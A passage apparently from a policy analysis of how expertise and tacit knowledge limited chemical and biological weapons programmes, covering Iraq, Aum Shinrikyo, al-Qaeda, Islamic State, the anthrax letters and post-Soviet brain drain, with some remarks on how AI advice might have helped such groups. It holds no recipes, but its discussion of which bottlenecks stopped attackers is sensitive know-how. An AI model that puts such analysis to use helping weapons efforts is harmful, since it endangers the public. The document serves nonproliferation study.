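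The evidence is also unusually good. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had rights of access to facilities, staff and documents that UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies, called unprecedented in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Iraq named about 200 people in the chemical programme, and inspectors identified another 1,400 from papers that included the complex's telephone directory and records of party meetings. The table draws mainly on UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*.

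| | Chemical programme | Biological programme |
|---|---|---|
| People directly involved | 1,500 to 2,000 | about 100, or about 500 on a wider count |
| Most skilled staff | about 60 with PhDs, 200 engineers | about 25 key people |
| Trained abroad | about 80% of PhDs, 40% of engineers | a core group with foreign PhDs |
| Where practical staff came from | army chemical corps, refineries, petrochemical plants | vaccine, drug and food industries |
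| Result by early 1991 | repeated use in war from 1983 | filled bombs and warheads, never used |

The higher figure for the biological programme is an estimate from Smithson's 2025 study and includes people who worked on delivery. UNMOVIC calls its figure of 100 a very rough approximation. The chemical programme was between three and twenty times larger, depending on the figures used. The gap among the most skilled people may have been smaller, although this compares people with PhDs to people in "key" roles.

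Iraq's chemical weapons were more effective than its biological ones. Iraq used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it killed civilians with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Saddam credited chemical weapons with winning the war against Iran. The biological programme filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads shortly before the 1991 war, but these weapons would probably have destroyed much of the agent or spread it poorly. The commander of Iraq's missile force thought they were useful for terror but had no military value. Inspectors concluded that Iraq was years away from mastering how to disperse biological agents.

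Even so, about 25 key people took the programme from a restart in 1983 to bulk production by 1990. They struggled most with the last stage, turning an agent into an effective weapon. The chemical programme's munitions and experience helped them less than one might expect, which supports the view that skill with one kind of weapon carries over poorly to the other.

Bad management explains some of the biological programme's weakness. Smithson describes scientists who proposed pet projects to officials unable to judge them. One result was a decision to make weapons from a toxin that can take decades to cause liver cancer, which bewildered the inspectors. But the chemical programme answered to many of the same people, and UNMOVIC credits central control with helping Iraq share its experts and concentrate resources on the leadership's priorities. Bad management alone therefore does not explain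 why the chemical programme did so much better.

### Skills, suppliers or war?

Iraq's chemical and biological weapons programmes differed more clearly in their access to weapons experience than in their supply of scientists. In the 1970s and 1980s many Iraqis took higher degrees abroad in both chemistry and biology, and the programmes recruited only a few of them. Both programmes could also draw on industry, the chemical one on refineries and the biological one on vaccine and food plants. But the chemical programme began with army officers who had trained in the United States, the Soviet Union and Egypt, and Egyptian specialists advised it in its early years. Egyptian officers had themselves trained at a Soviet military academy in the 1960s. Several armies openly taught chemical warfare, if only for defence, while very few people anywhere could have taught an Iraqi microbiologist to make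 a weapon. The CIA reported that foreign scientists went to Iraq in the late 1980s to help the biological programme, but by then Iraq had been using chemical weapons for years.

Iraq's earlier and later biological programmes also suggest that practical experience mattered more than academic ability. The programme of the 1970s attracted top graduates with offers of further study and travel, but it achieved little. By the mid-1980s recruiters valued loyalty to the ruling party above good grades, yet the later programme, under the British-trained microbiologist Rihab Taha, produced agents in bulk. UNMOVIC suggests that practical experience at Al Muthanna and an industrial site may explain the difference. This explanation is a guess, and the later team also had more political support and the chemical programme's facilities. Still, the difference fits the theory of tacit knowledge better than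 the idea that success depends on how many degrees a team holds.

Iraq's chemical and biological programmes both depended on foreign suppliers. The state oil refining organisation bought hundreds of pieces of equipment and thousands of tonnes of raw chemicals abroad for the chemical programme. The biological programme obtained organisms from foreign collections and about 40 tonnes of supplies for growing them, partly through the health ministry. Sellers were willing in both cases, and a refusal would have hurt the chemical programme more because it needed far more. The biological programme failed to buy its largest equipment and had to take machines from civilian plants. This may have slowed the work and reduced its capacity, but it does not explain the trouble with dispersal.

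Wartime demand best explains why Iraq's chemical programme advanced further than its biological one. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the chemical programme entered its active phase in 1981, and its weapons were in use by August 1983. The biological programme restarted only in 1983 and was ordered to begin a crash effort only in 1990, after the war with Iran had ended. UNMOVIC describes it as the smallest and last of Iraq's weapons programmes. The war brought the chemical staff money and priority, and they learned which weapons worked from years of use, while the biological team had only a few field tests.

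These explanations overlap, because the war also led Iraq to hire the chemists and place the orders. If Iraq had given biology the same priority from 1981, it would probably have had a larger and better biological programme by 1991. It is harder to say whether that programme would have matched the chemical one, since Iraq could not have hired experienced teachers for it as easily.

### How far the bottleneck claim holds for chemistry

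Expertise does not look like the main bottleneck for a state that has a chemical industry and wants a large stock of known agents. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors could destroy equipment and materials, but the specialists kept their knowledge. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Iraq had by 1994 lost all its capacity to make chemical weapons at Al Muthanna, along with its supply of raw chemicals. Many of the specialists were still in the country, yet nobody has found good evidence that Iraq resumed production before the invasion. The case shows that having experienced people was not enough, but it does not show that equipment alone was decisive, because sanctions and the fear of being caught also held Iraq back.

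Expertise still affected how fast states advanced. Soviet chemists learned from Germans, Egyptian officers from the Soviet Union, and Iraqis from both the Soviet Union and Egypt. This resembles the spread of the TEA laser. But a government may hire foreign advisers because they save time, even if its own chemists could eventually manage without them. The pattern is therefore evidence that teachers help, but only weak evidence that a programme needs them to succeed.

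Uglev thought that people could make the agents he had designed without a teacher. He warned that corrupt officials would only need to sell a formula, because the agents were very easy to produce once someone knew the technology. If he was right, explicit knowledge is much more useful in chemistry than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes it is in biology. But Uglev had spent 15 years on this work and wanted to alarm the public. Nobody seems to have interviewed him about each stage of the work, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did with veterans of the biological programmes.

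Scholars have written much less about how chemical weapons workers learned their jobs than about how biological weapons workers did. The inspection records from Iraq contain counts of people and purchases but little about failed batches or months of trial and error. Chemical weapons work may appear to need less tacit knowledge than biological weapons work partly because fewer researchers have looked for it. The difference is probably real, given how many states succeeded in making chemical weapons and how closely the work resembles ordinary industry, but its size is uncertain.

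The state programmes are a poor guide to what a small group could do. Soviet and Iraqi chemists had factories, trained operators and a government to buy their supplies and protect them from the police. The few chemists in a group without these might have to do the work of a whole industry, and their skill could then matter more than it did in either state programme.

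## Case studies of non-state groups: Aum Shinrikyo and others

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make chemical and biological weapons between 1990 and 1995. Its biological programme is the largest known outside a government. Members released what they hoped were biological weapons several times but caused no known deaths. The cult's nerve agent, sarin, killed 7 people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, far short of the apocalyptic war it wanted to start. One leader ran both efforts with the same money and followers, so the two can be compared, as in Iraq's case, but without a state's factories and protection.

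The main source on the weapons work is a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues interviewed and exchanged letters with former leaders of the cult (CNAS, 2011), some of whom were on death row. Bleek, a scholar who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in the summary *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned them closely about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

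The study lacks testimony from the most important witness, Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work and refused to meet the researchers. Other members said they did not know where he had got his material. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and some of the recollections imply quantities so large that Bleek doubts them. Japan executed the cult's founder, its leading chemist and Endo in July 2018, so researchers can no longer question them. Earlier accounts are probably even less reliable. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) called them a case study in "the serial propagation of misinformation".

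### Recruits, money and ministries

Shoko Asahara, a practitioner of acupuncture, massage and Chinese medicine, started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and several times as many in Russia. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the cult recruited them through yoga and meditation classes on university campuses and through its bookshops, computer shops and noodle restaurants. It also sought recruits with particular skills in the armed forces, the police and technology companies.

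Many recruits were graduates in their twenties and thirties who had dropped out of conventional careers, including physicists, doctors and an engineer from Japan's space agency. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Like many of the scientists who entered the Soviet programme, these recruits had not joined to make weapons. The cult turned violent gradually, and Bleek suggests that members who had taken part in one crime found it easier to take part in another and much harder to leave.

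Money did not obviously limit Aum Shinrikyo. Japanese officials put the cult's assets at about $1 billion, much of it from followers who had handed over everything they owned. The cult also ran legitimate businesses and sold religious goods. It held about two dozen properties in Japan, where it could build laboratories and factories out of sight, and Japanese law gave religious organisations tax exemptions and strong protection from official interference.

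Asahara organised his followers into ministries modelled on the Japanese government's. Hideo Murai, a physicist who had been a researcher at a steel company, ran the science ministry, which had more than 300 members. Endo was minister of health and welfare, and Tsuchiya led the team that made sarin, but their work overlapped. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Endo's ministry was responsible for both chemical and biological weapons, and the two men worked closely together. Most ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons work, and roughly a dozen people around Asahara carried out the attacks.

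### The same cult with two results

Endo had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then worked on viruses as a doctoral student, but his programme needed someone who had spent years growing bacteria. Tsuchiya's training was much closer to his task. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said when presenting the study that biologists need a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The study also found that the chemical team could buy what it needed on the open market. Because the biological team's leader had the wrong specialism, Aum's record is not a clean comparison of biology with chemistry, and a single case cannot show how much better an experienced bacteriologist would have done.

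The number of people probably mattered less. Many of the science ministry's 300 members had nothing to do with weapons, and the helpers at the production sites often did not know what they were making. This left the work to the few who did know. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, notes that the people who developed the agents also built the equipment for releasing them and carried out the attacks, though they had no experience of planning such operations. Meanwhile, more than 100 members were making assault rifles, which the cult could probably have bought on the black market in Russia.

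The biological programme was also short and interrupted. Asahara ordered it after he and his followers lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but members expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Biological work resumed in 1992, and its main attempts had failed by the end of 1993. The team therefore worked for at most about three years, in two separate periods. Soviet virologists at Vector had needed longer, even with experienced teachers.

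The same scare delayed the chemical programme, but it gained priority as the biological one failed. It also suffered from the same style of management. The cult chose people for weapons work partly for their devotion, kept them ignorant of one another's tasks and relied on unskilled members to run and maintain the plants, which Zanders blames for accidents and leaks. According to CNAS, leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

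These problems did not prevent the chemical team from making enough sarin for an attack, but they may have limited how much it made. The cult had designed its plant to produce thousands of kilograms a year. An accident closed the plant in the summer of 1994, and it was still out of use when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. In the autumn of 1994 the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers, which suggests its leaders believed that large-scale production needed experience the cult lacked. Soviet and Iraqi chemists had been able to get that experience from industry.

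Japanese police put little deliberate pressure on the cult. In 1993, neighbours of one of its buildings complained of a foul smell during a biological release. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Yet CNAS reports that even occasional police activity led the cult to shelve its chemical and biological weapons programmes several times. Fear of detection slowed both programmes for years, but it also hastened the cult's deadliest attack. In March 1995, cult members in the armed forces warned of a planned raid, and the cult attacked the subway to divert the police.

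### Why the biological programme failed

Bleek writes that the head of Aum's biological programme lacked tacit knowledge of work with bacteria, and takes the case as evidence that such knowledge matters more in biology than in chemistry. The contamination that spoiled some of the cult's production fits this reading well, since keeping unwanted organisms out depends partly on practised technique. Adalja (2015) notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book also uses Aum as one of its main cases.

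However, Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful organism to begin with. In that case it chose the wrong organism or could not obtain the right one, and a shortage of manual skill was not the cause. He also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several other problems would each probably have stopped the programme on its own. On this account, a lack of tacit knowledge would have been a later obstacle, but it may not have been what actually stopped the cult.

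There is stronger evidence that the programme was badly run. Tests on mice showed no clear effect from the cult's first biological product, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill. The leaders released it anyway, when a competent team would have stopped to find out what was wrong. Rosenau argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that a paranoid and sometimes violent group given to fantasy is badly suited to the scientific judgement such work demands. A former member's account supports this view, saying that Asahara explained the failures by deciding that the Americans had exaggerated the power of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

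But bad management cannot explain why the cult's chemistry worked and its biology did not. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) studied its chemical and nuclear efforts and found much the same faults, including fantastical thinking and capricious leadership. These faults seem to have harmed the chemical work less, perhaps because Tsuchiya's training matched his task, or because a chemist finds out sooner than a biologist whether a product is the right one.

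Zanders puts more weight on divided effort. Besides chemical and biological weapons, the cult pursued rifles, a laser gun, a nuclear device and a machine to cause earthquakes. He believes it would probably have solved its main technical problems if it had worked on chemical and biological weapons alone, but that it could not have narrowed its work because Asahara wanted to overthrow the state and thought he needed a whole arsenal. It is plausible that a narrower focus would have solved the problems of the chemical programme, which already had a working product, but this is doubtful for the biological programme, because more money and staff would not have helped leaders who ignored their own test results.

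Luck and haste explain some of what happened in the chemical attacks. An attempt to kill the head of a rival religious group in March 1994 failed when equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. At Matsumoto, the three judges the cult wanted to kill survived, partly because the attackers made mistakes. The cult prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry and used a small, poor-quality batch of agent. Bad luck is a weaker explanation for the biological programme, whose releases failed repeatedly over several years and in different places, though one attempt in March 1995 failed because the member responsible chose to leave the agent out.

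In Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci, a former American official, responded to the CNAS study by arguing that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics had prevented much greater harm. He may well be right about the chemical programme. The cult had a plant, trained chemists and sarin that killed, and it might have made far more with a few more months free of accidents and police scares. The argument is weak for the biological programme, because solving any one of its problems would have left the others.

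### What written advice could have fixed

The cult tried to make its weapons before the internet was widely useful, and long before AI models. The table sorts its failures by whether good written advice, from a model or anyone else, might have prevented them. The sorting is a judgement, since no source has tested this.

| Failure | Could written advice have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong starting choice | Plausibly, if the team had asked and believed the answer |
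| A plan beyond the team's ability | Plausibly, by warning the team off it |
| No outside review of results | Partly, though someone still had to act on bad news |
| A leader from the wrong specialism | Partly, since advice gives facts but not practice |
| Unskilled operators | Mostly not |
| Effort spread over too many weapons | Mostly not |
| Work stopped for fear of the police | No |

A sentence of advice might not have corrected even the wrong starting choice, which looks like the easiest of these mistakes to fix. Two important members told the CNAS team that the people working on one of the agents knew their starting material was harmless and believed they could get round the problem. If so, they had the information but overestimated their own ability, and an adviser would have had to persuade them of that. Such advice might not have made the cult less dangerous either, because a frank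 answer in 1992 could have led Asahara to give up on biology and move the biological programme's staff and money to the chemical programme sooner.

An AI model differs from a textbook most in that it can review a user's work. Zanders notes that a government can hire a specialist for a few months to solve one problem, while an illegal group has to convert the specialist to its cause and trust him to keep quiet. With a model, Endo could have asked whether his results made sense without bringing in a stranger. This is close to the claim that AI lets a group recruit fewer people. The benefit would have depended on whether the group used the answer, and leaders who were already exaggerating their progress had little reason to ask for criticism or to pass it on to Asahara.

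Advice could have helped least with the problems the two programmes shared. No document would have made Asahara patient or stopped his followers from dismantling laboratories whenever they feared a raid. A good manual might have prevented some accidents, but it would not have turned devout, untrained members into reliable plant operators in a few weeks. The Rajneeshees did better with fewer resources because their aims were more modest. Zanders points out that a qualified nurse ran their plot, whose training was enough for the group's limited task.

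### Al-Qaeda's search for a biologist

Al-Qaeda's leaders decided early on that they needed an expert. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's head, wrote to its military chief that finding a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to a biological weapon. A journalist later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* describes what followed.

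Al-Zawahiri had some access to explicit knowledge through published books and journal articles, but he still wanted a specialist. The group found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. Ahmed travelled to Europe, attended or gathered information on a scientific conference there, and wrote back that he had not obtained what the group wanted. He also complained about money, with some reason, since the initial budget for the whole chemical and biological programme was between $2,000 and $4,000. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000.

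His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was less qualified. Sufaat had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps and had a bachelor's degree from a university in California. An ally of the group introduced him to al-Zawahiri as someone who could lead the programme. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of late 2001 forced him to leave. He then asked a relative of that ally, a scientist at an Indonesian institute, to help restart the work, but the scientist refused.

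Accounts differ on how close the programme came to making a weapon. Harmouch (2026) writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained the organism they wanted and that only the invasion stopped them. Rauf reported failure in his letters, but they don't cover what Sufaat did later. The two researchers emphasise the group's failure to recruit scientists with access to collections of organisms. An American government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had thought. If Harmouch is right, the invasion interrupted the programme before it became clear whether Sufaat could make a weapon.

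The case is good evidence that the group's leaders saw expertise as their main constraint, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the programme was also short of money and time. The refusal in Indonesia shows that a group may find a specialist and still be unable to use him. An AI model without effective safeguards could replace some of a specialist's knowledge, but not his access to a laboratory.

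Al-Qaeda did have educated people. Peter Bergen, an American terrorism analyst, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) about a study he and a colleague published in 2006 on 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. Such people could probably learn parts of another field quickly, so they may belong to the middle group that Moulange thinks AI helps most. But engineers lack a microbiologist's training, and al-Qaeda still went looking for a microbiologist.

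### Islamic State and veterans of Iraq's programme

Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, found it easier to recruit experienced people. In January 2015 the American military announced that an air strike had killed Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked at Iraq's Al Muthanna complex under Saddam Hussein and joined al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch in 2005. In 2016 American forces captured another specialist, Sulayman Dawud al-Afari, who Iraqi officials said had worked in Saddam's military industries.

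At its height, the group also had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. Even so, its results were modest. It used crude chlorine devices dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas and loaded it into bombs and rockets, but at concentrations well below those used in the First World War. Bergen concludes that the group never created an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction.

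Abu Malik died before most of the work on mustard gas, so either he had already taught others enough to continue or the group had other people with the necessary skills. The group might have made nothing without experienced members, so its results do not show that experience was useless. They do fit the idea of communal knowledge, since a few veterans could have brought only part of the know-how of Iraq's large chemical programme. War explains the results equally well, because the group was under air attack and its enemies were hunting its specialists.

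Aum had no known veterans of a state weapons programme but still produced a nerve agent, which is generally harder to make than mustard gas. But its chemists had plenty of money and worked in peacetime. Experience in an earlier weapons programme therefore seems unnecessary for a small chemical attack, and it does not seem to be enough to build an effective arsenal.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

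The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. Its committee found that this evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and that the link to a flask in Ivins's care was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The committee did not clear Ivins or assess the rest of the investigation. It also found no scientific basis for estimating the time or skills the sender had needed.

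If the FBI is right about the 2001 anthrax letters, a government biologist working alone killed five people with a biological agent, while Aum, with about $1 billion, is not known to have killed anyone with one. Expertise may explain the difference, but the biologist also had the organism, a suitable laboratory and a legitimate reason to be in it. Aum lacked all of these as well as the right training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. If the FBI is wrong, the sender's training is unknown and the case is weak evidence about the value of expertise.

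### How little a few cases can show

According to Bleek, Aum and the sender of the letters are the only non-state actors known to have tried to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. Even with al-Qaeda's unfinished programme, there are far too few cases to estimate a success rate. Suppose we count Aum and al-Qaeda as two independent failed attempts. Both would fail 81 per cent of the time if each had a one-in-ten chance of success, and 25 per cent of the time if each had a one-in-two chance. We therefore can't tell from their failures whether the task is very hard or only moderately difficult.

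Researchers also know about only some of the attempts. Aum's biological releases went unnoticed when they happened, and the details came out because the cult later killed people with sarin and the police arrested its leaders. If the cult had disbanded at the end of 1993, its biological programme might still be unknown. Other groups may have failed unnoticed, and their failures would suggest that the task is harder than the known record indicates. An attack that doctors mistook for a natural outbreak would suggest that it is easier, though a large attack would be difficult to miss.

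Police stop some attempts before it is clear whether they would have worked. CTC Sentinel reports that in 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor who had links to an Islamic State affiliate and was carrying material for making a toxin. Militants in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018 had also tried to make the same toxin, and no one used a weapon in any of the three cases. Counting these cases as technical failures could overstate how hard the toxin is to make, because some of the plots may have failed only because police intervened quickly.

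Many groups never try to use chemical or biological weapons, since easier methods are available. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did, with no training from a terrorist group. Past attempts come mostly from people with an unusual attachment to these weapons, such as Asahara, whose choice owed more to his visions of the apocalypse than to any calculation of what would work. Their failures may be a poor guide to how more practical people would do, though practical people may also be the least likely to choose these weapons.

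The record is small, and writers can choose the case that supports their view. Brent and McKelvey cite Breivik's bomb, while those who doubt the threat prefer Aum's failures in biology. Zanders thinks few terrorist groups will ever match Aum's resources, which makes its poor results reassuring, but few groups are likely to be as badly led, either. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty but some are loaded. We can't tell from the comparison how many are loaded, but it is a fair warning against treating Aum as typical of the groups that might follow it.

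## Recruitment records, audits and surveys: former Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

Al-Qaeda's leaders searched for a suitable microbiologist and never found one. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people with far more relevant experience ran short of money. Western governments feared a *brain drain*, the movement of weapons scientists to other states or groups that want their skills. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress he was particularly worried about biological weapons specialists whose skills had no civilian use. Governments responded with *redirection programmes*, schemes that pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

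The 1990s were a rough test of how much expertise matters. If a shortage of skilled people was holding back weapons programmes in states such as Iran and Syria, those states should have hired Soviet specialists once they became cheap to hire, and the programmes should then have advanced. However, records of where the specialists went are poor, and there are several possible reasons why few seem to have gone to these states.

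### How many scientists were there to worry about?

GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) describes visits to six Russian institutes that had worked on biological weapons, where many senior scientists earned $40 to $80 a month. The purchasing power of their salaries had fallen by more than 75 per cent since 1991. The operating budget of Obolensk, a leading centre for bacterial research, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Smithson reports that unpaid staff at another institute near Moscow worked through the winter of 1999 in laboratories so cold that some equipment stopped working.

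Estimates of how many former Soviet weapons scientists were dangerous differ by a factor of 250. *Building a Forward Line of Defense*, by Luongo, Averre and colleagues, compares several of them.

| Estimate | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | former biological weapons staff who posed a real risk | Glenn Schweitzer, first director of the Moscow science centre |
| up to 15,000 | 5,000 senior scientists and 10,000 others with relevant skills | another senior official at the centre, speaking to GAO |
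| 5,000 to 10,000 | scientists with relevant skills | "recent figures" in Luongo and colleagues |
| about 100 | people able to make a weapon from start to finish | Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector |

These estimates mostly measure different things. Alibek's 100 is the relevant number for a group that hopes to get a weapon by hiring one person. It is plausible, because Soviet secrecy kept most staff from learning more than a small part of the work. The larger numbers are more relevant to a state with its own laboratories, which might need help with only one step. An engineer who knew a single stage of production would be little use to a group like al-Qaeda, but could be valuable to Iran.

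All of the figures are estimates. Two come from officials of the science centre, which had better access to the institutes than other outsiders did but whose budget depended on the size of the problem. The range of 5,000 to 10,000 may not be a separate estimate, because it uses the same two numbers that the centre's official gave GAO, and the official meant them to be added together.

Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for RAND, argued that technicians, retired staff and administrators also knew things a foreign programme could use, so it was a mistake to look only at scientists. Staff cuts make this point more important, because directors told GAO that they had dismissed technical and administrative staff to keep their senior scientists. Between 1990 and 1999 the virology centre Vector shrank from 4,000 people to 2,000, and Obolensk from 3,000 to 1,200. If practised manual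 skill matters as much as the theory of tacit knowledge holds, some of the dismissed staff had skills that the remaining scientists lacked.

### What is known about recruitment

Offers of work are better documented than departures. Officials at three of the six institutes GAO visited said representatives of countries of concern had approached them about questionable research and that they had refused. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute of bioorganic chemistry, said publicly that an Iranian delegation had invited him and his colleagues in 1997 to work in Tehran, and that the institute had declined. American officials told GAO that Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts that year, and had tried to get expertise or materials from at least 15 institutes.

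The main source on scientists who accepted offers is a December 1998 New York Times article. It reported that Iran was offering up to $5,000 a month, about 50 times a typical salary, and that most scientists had turned the offers down. Russian scientists told the newspaper that at least five of their colleagues had gone to Iran. One institute director and more than one American official assured Smithson that the article was accurate. Several later studies repeat the figure of five, but they took it from this article, so they do not confirm it.

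Smithson collected a few more cases. An American official told her that scientists from a Moscow epidemiology institute had worked in Iran for a year in 1994. Russian biologists recalled colleagues who had gone there to teach or to study AIDS, including one from Obolensk who had since come home. The biologists were sure these colleagues did not know anyone was recruiting them for weapons work. Some supposed recruits may therefore have done only ordinary science, though they could have passed on useful skills without realising it.

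The institute officials GAO met said they knew of no scientist who had moved to a country of concern, and that most of those who left had gone to the United States or Europe. The officials had an incentive to say this because their American funding depended on avoiding such countries, but the broad pattern is plausible. Tucker quotes a Pentagon official's estimate that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, though nobody knew how many had gone to states that might want biological weapons.

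Iran may have had more success at smaller and poorer institutes than at the leading laboratories. The institute of plant diseases at Golitsino had shrunk from 1,200 staff to 276 and could pay them only occasionally. In January 1999 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the institute's director had led a delegation to Tehran the year before and shared information about using plant diseases against crops. This is a single press report, but it would make sense for Iran to seek help where people were most desperate and had the least contact with Western donors.

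Other claims about Iran are weaker. In 1995 a London newspaper reported that Russian specialists had given Iran's biological programme a "quantum leap forward". In 1999 the National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group with an interest in making the government look dangerous, said that a general responsible for foreign recruitment had signed up several Russians. Neither account shows what the recruits did or whether Iran got closer to a weapon.

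The best-documented link to Syria was official. Russia and Syria agreed in 1992 to set up a Syrian centre for environmental protection that would also study defence against chemical weapons, and three of the Russians involved had reportedly worked on the novichok agents, according to Tucker and Vogel. Months before Tucker and Vogel reported this, Smithson had written that there was no sign of any chemical weapons scientist going astray. Both statements could be true, because scientists who work abroad under an agreement between governments have their own government's approval. Paying individual scientists to stay at home does little to prevent this kind of transfer.

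In 1995 the Russian security service charged General Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had dismissed from his disarmament post in 1994, with shipping 800 kilograms of raw chemicals for weapons to Syrian buyers. The charge concerned materials rather than expertise, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Israel's defence minister claimed in 1996 that Russian scientists were helping Syria make the nerve agent VX, and an Arabic newspaper in London reported in 1999 that Syria had loaded missiles with a novichok agent. Syria admitted in 2013 that it had a chemical arsenal, but this does not establish that Russians helped to build it.

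In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, the Ukrainian diplomat Shalkovskyi (2002) concluded that chemical and biological specialists had left Russia for states of concern only "to a very limited degree". Shalkovskyi found that Iran and Syria were the only such states that had seriously tried to use Russian expertise. This is probably right, but the thesis relies on newspapers and earlier studies, and some of its details are doubtful. For example, it puts the number of Biopreparat emigrants at 3,000, citing the same Pentagon official whom Tucker credits with the figure of 300.

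A scientist could also help a foreign programme without leaving home. Tucker described the possibility of "moonlighting by modem", in which a scientist advises a foreign project by email or fax, and of selling secret documents, but gave no confirmed case of either. Remote advice is the closest historical parallel to help from an AI model, because the expert answers questions but is not at the bench. A weapon built with such advice would be strong evidence that written advice can replace a visiting expert. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it can't, because an email leaves much less trace than a scientist who moves to Tehran.

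### How the redirection programmes worked

The largest programme was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create in 1992. It began funding research in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, followed a year later. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the two centres chose projects.

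A team of scientists wrote a proposal, and their own government had to approve it and certify that they had weapons experience. The centre then sent the proposal to the donors. US officials checked that the institute had no worrying foreign links, such as joint work with Iran in a sensitive field, and that the work could not support an offensive weapons programme. Scientists reviewed the quality of the research. The United States wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. Projects lasted from six months to more than three years, on subjects such as cancer drugs, nuclear safety and cleaning up pollution.

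The centres paid the scientists directly rather than through their institutes. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 for each day of project work, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day. Tucker put the usual grant at $400 to $700 a month. Iran's reported offers were at least seven times as large, but a scientist who took a grant could stay with family and friends.

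Between 1994 and 2001 the United States appropriated $227 million for the two centres, which also supported nuclear and missile scientists. According to Tucker and Vogel, only about 13 per cent of the Moscow centre's grants from 1994 to 1998 went to biology projects, and 3 per cent to chemistry. Smithson explains that the founders gave priority to nuclear scientists partly because people with degrees in chemistry and microbiology live in almost every country. That reasoning assumes that a civilian biologist can easily become a weapons biologist, which the Soviet experience at Vector suggests is wrong. Able civilian virologists there needed about five years to learn weapons work.

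The United States allocated only about $20 million across all its programmes to projects for former biological weapons scientists from 1994 to 1999. By 1999 it had supported more than 2,200 people from the biological institutes, including about 745 senior scientists. Both headcounts are about 15 per cent of the totals the centre's official had estimated. Alarmed by Iran's recruiting, the US government planned to spend $220 million on the institutes over the next five years, about half of it on civilian research.

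The US Department of Energy ran a separate scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories to develop commercial products. GAO found that 63 per cent of the money stayed with the American laboratories and companies, partly because an American laboratory scientist cost about $250,000 a year including overheads, while the scheme budgeted $5,400 for a former Soviet one. By 1999 none of the scheme's biotechnology projects had led to a commercial product. This was a serious weakness, because a scientist who depends on grants has not found a new career and may be in the same position when the grants end.

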